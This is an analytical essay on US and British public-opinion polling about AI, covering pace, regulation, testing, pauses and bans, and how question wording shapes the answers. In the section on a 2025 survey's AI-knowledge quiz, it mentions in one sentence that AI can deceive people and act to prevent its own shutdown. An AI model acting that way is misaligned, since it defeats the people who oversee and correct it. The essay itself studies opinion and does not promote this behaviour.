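# The claim that public opinion supports stronger AI measures than policymakers assume

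## What the claim says and how advocates came to make it

Since 2023 pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans whether AI development should slow down or come under stricter rules, and more have usually said yes than no. Advocates of strict rules argue that the public already backs measures such as a pause in AI development or compulsory safety testing, that politicians wrongly treat these measures as too extreme to propose, and that advocates should therefore ask for more than they do. The argument relies on the gap between polls and policy in the United States. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, and noted that the Trump administration had rejected calls for a slowdown.

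### The terms

The Overton window is the range of policies that a politician can back at a given time without seeming extreme. Joseph Overton, a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, came up with the idea in the mid-1990s to explain to possible donors how an organisation that neither fights elections nor votes on bills could influence the law. The Mackinac Center's *What is the Overton Window* (2025) gives drunk driving as an example. Americans were fairly lenient about it until Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which Candace Lightner founded in 1980 after her daughter's death, spent decades lobbying for a higher drinking age and lower alcohol limits. All 50 states now have tough penalties, and a politician who proposed weakening them would be very unpopular.

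The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* quotes the center's own definition, on which the window depends mainly on what politicians "believe they can support and still win re-election". A policy with majority support can therefore lie outside the window, either because politicians do not know about the majority or because they expect no reward for acting on it. Advocates of strict AI rules think that AI policy is in this position, though the window may already be moving. In 2026 legislators in the United States and Britain introduced bills to ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). These bills show that some legislators will publicly back a ban, but not that most could do so without risking re-election.

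Stated support is the share of people who favour a measure when a pollster asks. When YouGov (2023), a polling company, asked 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023 about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, 69% supported it. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, especially when they vote. The two can differ widely. Later that month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause, and that 72% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. Those shares total 123%, so at least 23% of adults must have supported a pause while worrying little or not at all about those effects.

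Polls also differ in how they find their respondents. To build a probability panel, a pollster randomly draws households from a list that covers nearly the whole population and invites the people who live there. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, polls a panel of this kind. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) draws on the Center's polling. An opt-in panel is made up of volunteers, who usually answer online and for a reward. In April 2023, YouGov used its opt-in panel for a second poll on the pause. It drew a random sample of people from a large census survey, picked panel members who resembled them, and then weighted the answers by age, race, education, past vote and other traits. These steps correct for a panel with too many graduates or too few Republicans, but not for volunteers who think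 differently about AI from other people of the same age, education and party.

### The argument in five steps

Advocates rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from their various statements, it runs as follows.

1. Majorities of the public favour strong measures on AI. "Strong" covers policies of very different severity. Mandatory standards are safety and security requirements that developers must meet by law while development continues. A slowdown is any policy meant to make development proceed less quickly. A pause is a temporary halt to the development of systems above some level of capability, and a ban is a legal prohibition on building a class of systems, either permanently or until a stated condition holds.
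2. These majorities survive changes of wording. They do not come from a leading question or from a pollster who mentions only one side's case.
3. Policymakers believe that support is weaker than it is. This is elite misperception, a systematic error by politicians, their staff or other influential people about what the public thinks.
4. The support can become political pressure, that is, a cost or reward that politicians expect from voters, donors or organised groups for what they do on AI.
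5. Advocates therefore can and should ask for more.

Each step of the argument can fail even if the others hold. Majorities may want safety tests but not a ban, and those majorities may shrink when a poll question mentions China or the cost. Legislators may already know what the polls show. Voters may favour a pause but choose their representative based on grocery prices. Advocates who have real pressure behind them may still do better to use it on a modest bill that can pass, and the dispute over larger demands starts from this last possibility.

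It also matters which step fails, because the remedies differ. If legislators underestimate support, showing them good polls might be enough to change what they do. If they have read the polls but expect nobody to base their vote on the issue, another poll won't help, and advocates need organisers, money or candidates. The fifth step is somewhat separate from the rest, because someone who thinks that advanced AI threatens human survival may want a ban whatever the public thinks. For that person, the polls matter only in deciding whether it is worth asking for a ban now.

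### How the argument arose

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Days later, in its poll of 3 April, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", and gave no opposing view. Of those who answered, 41% strongly supported a pause and 28% somewhat supported it, while 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure.

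After criticism in the press and on social media, YouGov ran the second poll, of 1,000 citizens, and randomly assigned them to one of three wordings. When the question included no arguments, 57% were in favour and 22% against. The figures were 61% and 19% with the original wording, and 60% and 20% with a version that added the critics' case. Rethink Priorities used a more neutral wording, which said that "some" technology leaders had signed and gave the view of other leaders who disagreed. It found lower support, at 51%, and higher opposition, at 25%.

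Neither organisation made any claim about what policymakers believed. Rethink Priorities expected Americans to be receptive to well-designed regulation, but thought stances more extreme than the public's own might have "little mass appeal". It also warned that questions on so unfamiliar a subject might elicit "pseudo-opinions", answers that people give because someone has asked. In April 2023 there was evidence for the first step and some evidence for the second, but nobody had yet used it to make a political argument.

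The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a new think tank led by Daniel Colson, published a poll at its launch in August 2023. Its release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, reported an online YouGov survey of 1,001 voters conducted from 18 to 21 July. The survey found that 72% preferred slowing down the development of AI and 8% preferred speeding it up. It also found that 62% were mainly concerned about AI and 21% mainly excited, and that 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate it. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported that, in the same poll, 56% supported a federal agency for AI, 14% opposed it and 30% were unsure.

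AIPI said that policymakers had to legislate if they did not want to be "out of touch with Americans". It added that the strong majority for a slowdown gave politicians an incentive to support one, which is the fourth step of the argument. In this first full version of the argument, AIPI also conceded the main objection to it, that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023) quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that the results "appear to show a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion". He was right to hedge, because the survey had not questioned any elites. He was comparing voters' answers with a general impression of what technology leaders and politicians thought. The 72% was also high for its time. AI Impacts, a research group that compiled polls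 from that year, listed one by the firm Public First in which 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted it to continue at about the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate it. In Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% thought the pace was too fast and 30% thought it was fine.

In the terms above, Colson's own reading of his polls supports mandatory standards rather than a halt to AI development. In another AIPI survey in June 2024, three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible. Colson then told TIME that voters did not see stopping AI development as an option, but also thought it risky to leave the industry alone and wanted "some third way", with guardrails.

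Others took the same numbers as grounds for a pause. Holly Elmore, an organiser of the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in 2023 that people who worked on AI safety had neglected the public. In her view, they had put nearly all their effort into persuading companies and officials from the inside, even though comfortable majorities already worried about AI and supported a pause. She wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to developing the most advanced models until it was safe to continue. She argued that polls, letters and protests would make politicians see such a proposal as less politically risky and help them resist the industry's lobbyists. She thought even a failed demand for a pause would help, because licensing or monitoring would look moderate beside it.

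Elmore looked back on this in *Overton window shift amnesia* in June 2026. She had asked AI safety experts in Berkeley about a pause because the idea had polled so well after the open letter. They told her that a pause was all but impossible, that the public did not find the issue salient, and that politicians would feel they were taking a risk. So the people Elmore accused of misjudging the window were first of all her own colleagues. They mostly doubted the fourth step, since they accepted the poll numbers but denied that much would follow from them.

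The Center for AI Policy took the argument to Congress. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, described the group's mission as convincing Congress directly to pass strong AI safety legislation. Its article *When polling is ahead of politicians*, which drew on AIPI's June 2024 survey, asserted that voters of both parties preferred safety to speed and that Congress had not yet acted on their preferences. The article said this delay was normal, since polls had shown majorities for marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance years before politicians began to draft laws. It said advocates would need time and effort to turn opinion into demands that politicians could not resist.

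Two of those examples undercut the article's optimism. Many states have legalised marijuana, but Congress has enacted neither term limits for its own members nor universal health insurance, despite decades of favourable polls. The comparison supports the claim that a policy can be popular without being law, but it gives little reason to expect that popular policies will eventually be enacted. Green-Lowe later appealed for donations to the center, warning that it would otherwise have to close within 30 days.

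Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, made the most aggressive version of the argument. It first released its polling memo in November 2025, on the same day as reports on technology companies' spending against state AI laws. The updated version, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (April 2026), compiled other organisations' polls under 24 headings. It asserted that voters in both parties oppose the development and deployment of AI and support its "aggressive regulation or prohibition". The press release, *Americans Want an Aggressive Crackdown on AI*, called what voters want "draconian".

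The polls in the memo are milder than that. Most concern rules for AI that people would keep using, such as safety tests, labels on political deepfakes, and parental controls on chatbots. In a Gallup poll, 80% would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities then developed more slowly. Two polls cover preemption, a federal law that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. In one of these, a YouGov survey from November 2025, 57% opposed adding preemption to a military spending bill and 19% were in favour. Only one poll, a Future of Life Institute survey, covers pausing or halting advanced AI, and 64% of its respondents wanted an immediate pause until the technology was proven safe. Responses to an Ipsos poll on the list were mixed, with 66% agreeing that AI development needs to slow down and 76% feeling that people need to keep up with its advance.

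Public Citizen wrote that legislators who side with the technology industry are "on the wrong side of public opinion". This charge does not require legislators to have misread the public, since one who depends on technology donors may know the polls very well. AIPI had warned of politicians who were out of touch, and the Center for AI Policy had described politicians who were slow. None of these groups offered a measurement of what legislators think voters want, so advocates introduced the third step with much less evidence than they had for the first.

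By September 2026, the argument was tied to a specific bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported a poll on Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's proposal to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

### Who commissions the polls

Gallup, Pew Research Center and the AP-NORC Center ask about AI much as they ask about other public questions, but many of the polls that advocates quote come from organisations with a policy to promote. One such organisation, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), said in its launch release that the field lacked a body to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it meant to "pressure lawmakers to take action". In a later funding appeal, AIPI put its basic budget for 2026 at $3.87 million, with about a quarter for polling, research and events. Much of its recent money had come from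 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which backs work on threats to humanity's survival. Colson also runs a separate lobbying group, the AI Policy Network, according to AIPI's website.

Slingshot, the public-relations firm that managed AIPI's launch, says in *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute*, an account written to attract clients, that it pitched poll results to technology and political reporters as exclusives. It says the coverage "created a permission structure for policymakers". In campaign jargon, a permission structure is a reason that lets someone take a position they would otherwise find risky. Slingshot was claiming, in effect, that telling politicians what the public already accepted had widened the range of positions they could take.

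Other groups use polls in particular fights. Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) reported that 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, and accused Senator Ted Cruz of not listening to Americans. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, cited its own polling in *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*, part of a campaign to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Tech Oversight (2026) published a letter that cited polls to urge candidates to refuse money from the AI industry's super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which wrote the pause letter, also commissioned surveys, and published one finding that is awkward for its cause, that Americans' knowledge of AI is "broad, but not deep".

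The sponsors of these polls mostly hire established firms, and independent pollsters have also found majorities for slower development, so the polls shouldn't be dismissed because of who paid for them. A sponsor's interest can more easily affect which questions are asked and which figure goes in the headline. In November 2026 the AI Policy Institute stated on its home page that 82% prefer slowing down the development of AI and 8% prefer speeding it up, and TIME had printed the same figures in 2024. The August 2023 release gave 72% and 8%. When the survey came out, advocates quoted the 82% as the share who said that AI should go slowly and deliberately, so that figure probably comes from a different question in the same poll. People can want AI to go slowly and deliberately without wanting it to go slower than it already does.

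## What the polls find, from mild measures to bans

In polls from 2025 and 2026, most Americans supported nearly every AI restriction they were asked about, including a halt to superhuman AI until scientists agree that it is safe. Far fewer supported giving up superhuman AI altogether. When one survey let people choose between waiting for proof of safety and never building it, only three in ten chose never building it.

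### Whether AI is moving too fast

The mildest position that pollsters measure is that AI is moving too fast, since it doesn't call for any policy. The best recent figures come from the AP-NORC Center, which interviewed 2,140 adults on its probability panel from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Another 27% called the pace about right, according to the Associated Press story on the poll, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Among Democrats 76% said too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. The margin of error is wider for each party than for the whole sample, so the Republican figure is hard to distinguish from an even split.

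AP-NORC also asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so of protecting American workers. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. President Trump's stated reason for resisting a slowdown is competition with China, the aim that the fewest people rated highly. However, respondents rated each aim separately, so the poll doesn't show which they would choose when two aims conflict, such as human control and economic growth.

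Other polls put the share who say "too fast" between half and 71%. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reported that 63% said too quickly, 19% about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. AP-NORC found nearly the same share for "too fast" with almost no undecided respondents, which suggests that the majority does not come from pushing undecided people into an answer. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

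The lowest figure comes from a poll for a new organisation that Alex Bores launched after losing a race for Congress in New York in which the AI industry made him a top target. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor, reports that half of the 1,502 registered voters polled in September thought AI was moving too fast, a smaller share than any in Hendrix's collection. A sponsor who wanted an alarming number would be unlikely to choose this one, so sponsorship does not explain the spread, though part of it may come from who was interviewed. AP-NORC and Pew sample all adults, Bores's group polled registered voters, and AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) covered 1,007 likely voters.

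### More regulation in general

Slightly more people want more regulation than object to the pace. From 16 June to 19 July 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, asked 1,320 adults on a probability panel whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% answered too little, 22% about right and 8% too much, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The share answering too little was 80% among Democrats and 58% among Republicans.

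Many people who like AI or use it heavily also want more regulation of it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that in the center's previous wave, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country said the government had done too little to regulate it. In the summer wave, 63% of heavy AI users said the same, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month.

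YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April. It found that 48% wanted AI to be much more regulated and 27% somewhat more, while only 9% wanted no change and 4% wanted less. In a Fox News poll in May, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). The Fox result is weaker evidence that people want more regulation, because a voter who wants the federal government to override state rules could also call the matter urgent.

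None of these questions named a rule. A person who wants labels on AI-generated pictures and a person who wants the government to license every large model can both answer "much more regulated". There was no majority when YouGov asked the same respondents about a real dispute over who makes the rules. On the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws, 40% were opposed, 31% were in favour and 30% were unsure. Opponents led by nine points on this plain question, compared with 38 in the YouGov survey that Public Citizen cited, which tied preemption to a military spending bill. Many people may not have decided who should be in charge. In Annenberg's spring wave, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI and 15% wanted the states to, while a third were not sure.

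### A regulator and compulsory testing

Support for a specific regulator is at least as high as support for regulation in general. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported on 2 October that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The Harris Poll and HarrisX conducted the survey for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies. The result is well above the 56% who backed a federal agency in AIPI's first poll, but the Harvard/Harris question described the agency as bipartisan, which probably helped because many Americans trust neither party with AI.

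The most detailed evidence on compulsory testing is a survey that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in 2025. The research firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel from 29 September to 5 October, and put the margin of error at 2.2 points. The firm describes all its respondents as randomly selected, but it does not describe recruiting the panel itself at random from the population, so the sample is less certain to be representative than AP-NORC's. According to the institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12% opposed strong regulation. About 73% wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment.

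This is a demanding standard. A regulator must review a new medicine's trials before a drug company can sell it, but an American AI developer needs no comparable approval to release a model. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents put international scientific organisations first, national regulators close behind, and technology companies fourth. Only the 15% of respondents who knew least about what AI can do put the companies first.

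### Conditions on building superhuman AI

Few people have a ready opinion on superhuman AI, so the survey had to explain it first. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the descriptions. The first defined "expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks. The second defined "superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best human performance in almost all mental work. It also stated that companies intended to build such systems, and that many researchers thought they could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Both described the technology as controversial, with proponents and critics.

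Respondents then rated reasons for and against building superhuman AI, and most accepted both kinds. Solving major scientific problems was a good reason to build it for 67%, and the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to for 66%. Asked how superhuman AI should be developed, 64% wanted nobody to build it yet, made up of 30% who said it should never be developed and about 34% who wanted to wait for scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. For expert-level AI, 17% said never and 40% wanted to wait. Only 5% wanted either technology developed as quickly as possible.

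What the 34% would accept depends on what counts as scientific agreement. Their position would be close to mandatory standards if a panel of experts could certify a system after a year of tests, but it would effectively be a ban if no test could satisfy the experts. The question also asked how the technology should be developed and did not mention a law against it, although a government could hardly enforce their answer without one.

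Opposition was stronger among people who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge. Bryson Gillette asked respondents which of 16 things AI could already do. Among high scorers, 72% opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. Advocates could fairly cite this against the claim that people fear AI only because they don't understand it. But the right answers included that AI can deceive people and can act to prevent its own shutdown, so a high score partly reflects whether someone has heard the case for worrying about AI, and such people would naturally be more cautious. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more willing than others to let development continue.

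The firm returned to the subject a year later, when Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so they do not show whether opposition changed over the year.

### A pause or a ban

The 64% support for an immediate pause that Public Citizen cited comes from the same autumn 2025 survey, whose other results suggest that this support is less firm than it looks. Respondents rated each approach separately and could support more than one. Heavily regulated development, regulation like that of pharmaceuticals and regulation like that of ordinary software all had at least as much support as the pause. This means at least 28% of respondents supported both a pause and software-style regulation. Software needs no government approval before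 release in most uses, so people who supported both regulating AI like software and immediately stopping all advanced development probably didn't see the two as alternatives.

The pause ranked among the top three approaches for women, people without a degree, people in households earning under $50,000 and people who had hardly or never used AI. It also ranked in the top three for people with low knowledge scores, but 39% of them also supported unrestricted development, so some of the support for a pause seems to come from people who say yes to most proposals about AI. Better-informed respondents ranked drug-style regulation first, though 79% of them thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI.

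An advocate can reply that the pause still has a majority, and that other polls agree. In the September 2026 poll on the Sanders and Casar bill, 68% of voters were in favour. But a CBS News poll from the same month, reported in *Will AI harm humans?*, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, yet wanted to slow development rather than stop it. These results can be consistent if people take "pause until proven safe" to mean slowing down, since it includes a condition that "stop" does not.

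Support is highest for an agency and for testing before release. As the measures become stricter, it drops sharply only at a permanent ban.

| Position | Poll | Respondents | What the question asked | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast | AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults, probability panel, ±2.9 points | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slow | Labow |
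| More regulation | Annenberg, 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 adults, probability panel, ±3.5 points | Whether government has done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" | 68% too little, 8% too much | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| A regulator | Harvard/Harris, reported 2 October 2026 | US voters | Whether a bipartisan government agency should regulate AI | 74% in favour | MediaPost |
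| Testing before release | Bryson Gillette, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults, text message and online panel, ±2.2 points | Support for regulation "like pharmaceuticals" | About 73% in favour | Future of Life Institute |
| An immediate pause | Same survey | Same | Support for an "immediate pause" until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% in favour | Future of Life Institute |
| No superhuman AI for now | Same survey | Same | How superhuman AI should be developed | 64%, counting those who said never | Bryson Gillette |
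| No superhuman AI ever | Same survey | Same | Same question | 30% | Bryson Gillette |

Gaps of a few points between rows mean little because the questions and samples differ. The gap between 64% and 30% is more reliable because both figures come from the same people answering the same question. It also matters most for advocates of a ban, since most Americans in the survey would prohibit superhuman AI for now, but fewer than half of that majority would prohibit it permanently.

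### Party, age and sex

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans. The gap was 22 points both when AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI and when Annenberg asked about regulation. Still, more than half of Republicans took the cautious side in both polls, and heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in both parties in Bryson Gillette's survey. Support for letting companies build superhuman AI under current conditions leans Republican. Sixteen percent of adults held this view, and 47% of them were Republicans.

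Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Only 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half thought their own side was better on AI. In its spring survey, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the narrowest of the eight, but it is still very wide for a supposedly bipartisan issue. Democrats and Republicans partly agree on what they want done about AI, but they mostly answer as partisans when a question names politicians.

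Polls disagree on how concern about AI varies with age. In the Economist/YouGov poll, people aged 65 and over were the most likely to say that AI was advancing too quickly, at 79%, while a third of younger adults thought the pace was about right. Four months later, AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older. The difference may arise because older people who volunteer for online surveys aren't typical of their age group. It could also reflect a real change, as young Americans have been turning against AI during 2026. Age makes little difference to views on regulation. In Annenberg's summer wave, 74% of adults under 30 and 70% of those aged 65 and over said the government had done too little, a gap well within the margin of error for groups of 200 to 300 people. However, 47% of the young people predicted that AI would have a negative effect on the country,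 compared with 30% of the oldest group.

Women are more cautious than men, at least about the most advanced systems. In Bryson Gillette's survey, women made up 55% of those who opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, and men made up 66% of those who would let it go ahead. If women were 51% of the sample, women opposed building it by about 69% to 11%, and men by about 59% to 22%.

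### How views have moved since 2023

Claims that the public is turning against AI often compare polls that asked different questions. In 2023, 72% of respondents to an AIPI poll favored slowing down, and in 2026, 64% of respondents to an AP-NORC poll answered "too fast". The lower second figure does not show that concern has fallen, because the questions differed. Only questions repeated in the same words can show a change, and few pollsters have repeated theirs for long.

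Pew Research Center has the longest such series, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the answers since December 2022, when 38% were more concerned than excited. That share rose to 52% by August 2023 and has barely changed since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The share who were more excited fell from 15% to 10% in the first eight months and was 9% in 2026. The newest wave had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points, precise enough to detect a large shift. On this measure, concern about AI jumped in the months after ChatGPT's launch but has not risen further in the three years since, even though AI systems have become much more capable.

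Other poll series suggest that opinion has hardened somewhat in the past two years, mostly on narrower questions. Pew found that the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the demand for more regulation at 66% in October, six points above December 2025. These results are compatible with Pew's flat line, because people whose worry has stayed the same may still become more impatient if the technology advances and the government does little about it.

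Opinion on AI regulation changed much less between Annenberg's two 2026 survey waves than opinion on local data centres. The share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, which is within the margin of error even though most respondents took part in both waves. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. That increase is far too large to be chance, so the survey could detect a real change in opinion.

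In a polling series by Gallup and Bentley University, Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults. Pew asks how people feel about AI in daily life, while Gallup also asks about its use by businesses and its effect on jobs. Opinion has not moved in a single direction since 2023, and none of these series tracks support for a pause or a ban.

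### Britain and other countries

*What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (2025), by Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, reviews polls from many countries for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In one of them, a September 2023 survey in Britain, 60% of respondents said their government was doing too little to regulate AI and 3% said too much. Americans also favored more regulation by a wide margin in Annenberg's polls. In October 2023, 48% of Britons thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 38% thought the opposite.

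In an international survey from October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, 71% of people disagreed with the statement that AI regulation is not needed. True support for regulation may be higher, because some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster shows them. In the same survey, support for regulation rose between 2020 and 2022 from 57% to 66% in the United States and from 66% to 80% in Britain. Demand for AI rules was therefore already high and growing before the pause letter and before advocates began to base a political argument on it.

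People in other countries were no more certain than Americans about who should make the rules. Across the countries in the 2022 survey, 67% favoured regulation by government and existing regulators, 67% by an independent AI regulator and 64% by industry. The most popular option, at 70%, was for them to share the task. Many respondents must have chosen several options. In Britain, 68% of adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and in May 2023 only 18% were confident that technology companies would develop it responsibly.

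These foreign polls show support for regulation in general, the second-mildest position in the American data, but do not test support for a pause or a ban. Polls in the United States and Britain also cover international cooperation, which the worldwide pause Elmore wants would require. In July 2023, after hearing arguments for each side, 41% of American voters preferred international AI regulation and 24% preferred national regulation. In September 2023, 64% of British adults thought that governments internationally were doing too little to regulate AI. But in another survey, 58% of British adults doubted that countries could work together effectively on AI safety.

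## How the wording of the question changes the answer

The second step of the advocates' argument, that majorities for strong AI measures persist when the wording changes, holds for compulsory safety testing but not for a ban on more powerful AI. The majority for a ban disappears when people can choose mandatory standards instead.

The best source on this is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute asked the same people about similar policies in several ways and published every question in full. The respondents came from opt-in panels.

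### Agreeing with a statement

The survey's three agree/disagree questions, which present one statement and ask whether the respondent agrees, produced its largest majorities. A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems had 86% agreement, and a call for Congress to address the risk of losing control had 84%. On the third question, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. No more than 8% disagreed with any of the three.

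Items like these are open to acquiescence bias, the tendency of some respondents to agree with whatever statement they see. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser demonstrated this in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They asked one random group of Americans whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and another whether they agreed with the opposite statement, that social conditions were more to blame. Majorities of both groups agreed.

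A pollster can estimate the bias by showing some respondents the opposite statement. The June survey did not do this, but the AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience) survey came close. It questioned 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023 (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*), and 71% of those with an opinion supported government regulation that slows AI development. When the item was worded in terms of opposition instead, 37% opposed such regulation. If 37% are against, at most 63% can be in favour, so the tendency to agree may have added about eight points to the 71%, though a majority would remain without them.

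Acquiescence only partly explains why the June figures exceed 80%. The item on Congress combines a claim that losing control of AI is a serious risk with a demand for action, so people who agree with only one can't answer accurately. The off-switch item leaves out who would control the switch and what it would cost to build, and few people object to a safety device when no cost is mentioned.

One-sided wording may matter less than critics of these polls suppose. In YouGov's 2023 experiment on the six-month pause, adding the case against the pause to the question lowered support by only one point. With about 330 people per version, YouGov could have missed a difference of five or six points, but it is very unlikely to have missed a 20-point difference.

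### What people can choose instead

Answers shift much more when the alternative changes. Most of the June survey's policy questions were forced choices between two stated positions, though respondents could also answer "not sure". Three of these questions compared the same three policies, two at a time. Under "no regulation", users would be solely responsible for illegal activity and AI developers would face no new rules. Under "guardrails", which amount to mandatory standards, developers would have to build in protections against extreme risks. The "ban" would make it illegal to build AI systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe. Three more questions offered similar choices about data centres in the respondent's own community.

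| First policy | Share | Second policy | Share | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | 78% | No regulation | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban | 63% | No regulation | 17% | 19% |
| Temporary ban | 21% | Mandatory standards | 66% | 13% |
| No local data centres | 57% | Data centres without AI rules | 21% | 22% |
| No local data centres | 38% | Data centres with AI guardrails | 47% | 15% |
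| Data centres with AI guardrails | 73% | Data centres without AI rules | 6% | 20% |

The ban leads by 46 points when the alternative is no regulation, but trails by 45 points when the alternative is mandatory standards. The AI Policy Institute mentions split-sample experiments, in which different people get different versions of a question, in its description of the method. However, its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) list all 1,007 respondents under both ban questions, so the same people answered both, and it is possible to work out how many must have given each pair of answers.

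In one question 63% chose the ban over no regulation, and in the other 66% chose standards over the ban. Because those shares add up to 129%, at least 29% of respondents must have made both choices, ranking standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. The true share is probably higher, because 29% assumes the smallest possible overlap between the two groups.

When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of respondents chose the ban. At most 21% chose it both then and when the alternative was standards, so at least 42% of respondents, or two thirds of the ban's original supporters, switched to standards or "not sure". Graduates dropped the ban at a higher rate than other people. Against no regulation, it had the support of 63% of both groups, but against standards its support fell to 13% among graduates and 25% among people without a degree.

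The order of the options does not explain the collapse in support for the ban. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that people comparing two proposals picked the first one listed 55.8% of the time, regardless of its content. The institute's published wording lists the ban second in the question it won and first in the question it lost, so any advantage from being listed first would have helped the ban in the question it lost.

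Supporters of a ban can object that the standards option promises too much. It describes guardrails that prevent AI from evading human control, but in the institute's own summary of the debate, proponents of regulation call keeping AI under human control an unsolved problem. Anyone who believes the promise has little reason to want a ban. If nobody knows how to build such guardrails, a law requiring them would either stop development, as a ban would, or fail to protect anyone. A fairer question would offer standards that reduce the danger but might not work. The objection is a reasonable criticism of the question but less useful for predicting politics, because the sponsors of a safety bill will also tell voters that it will work.

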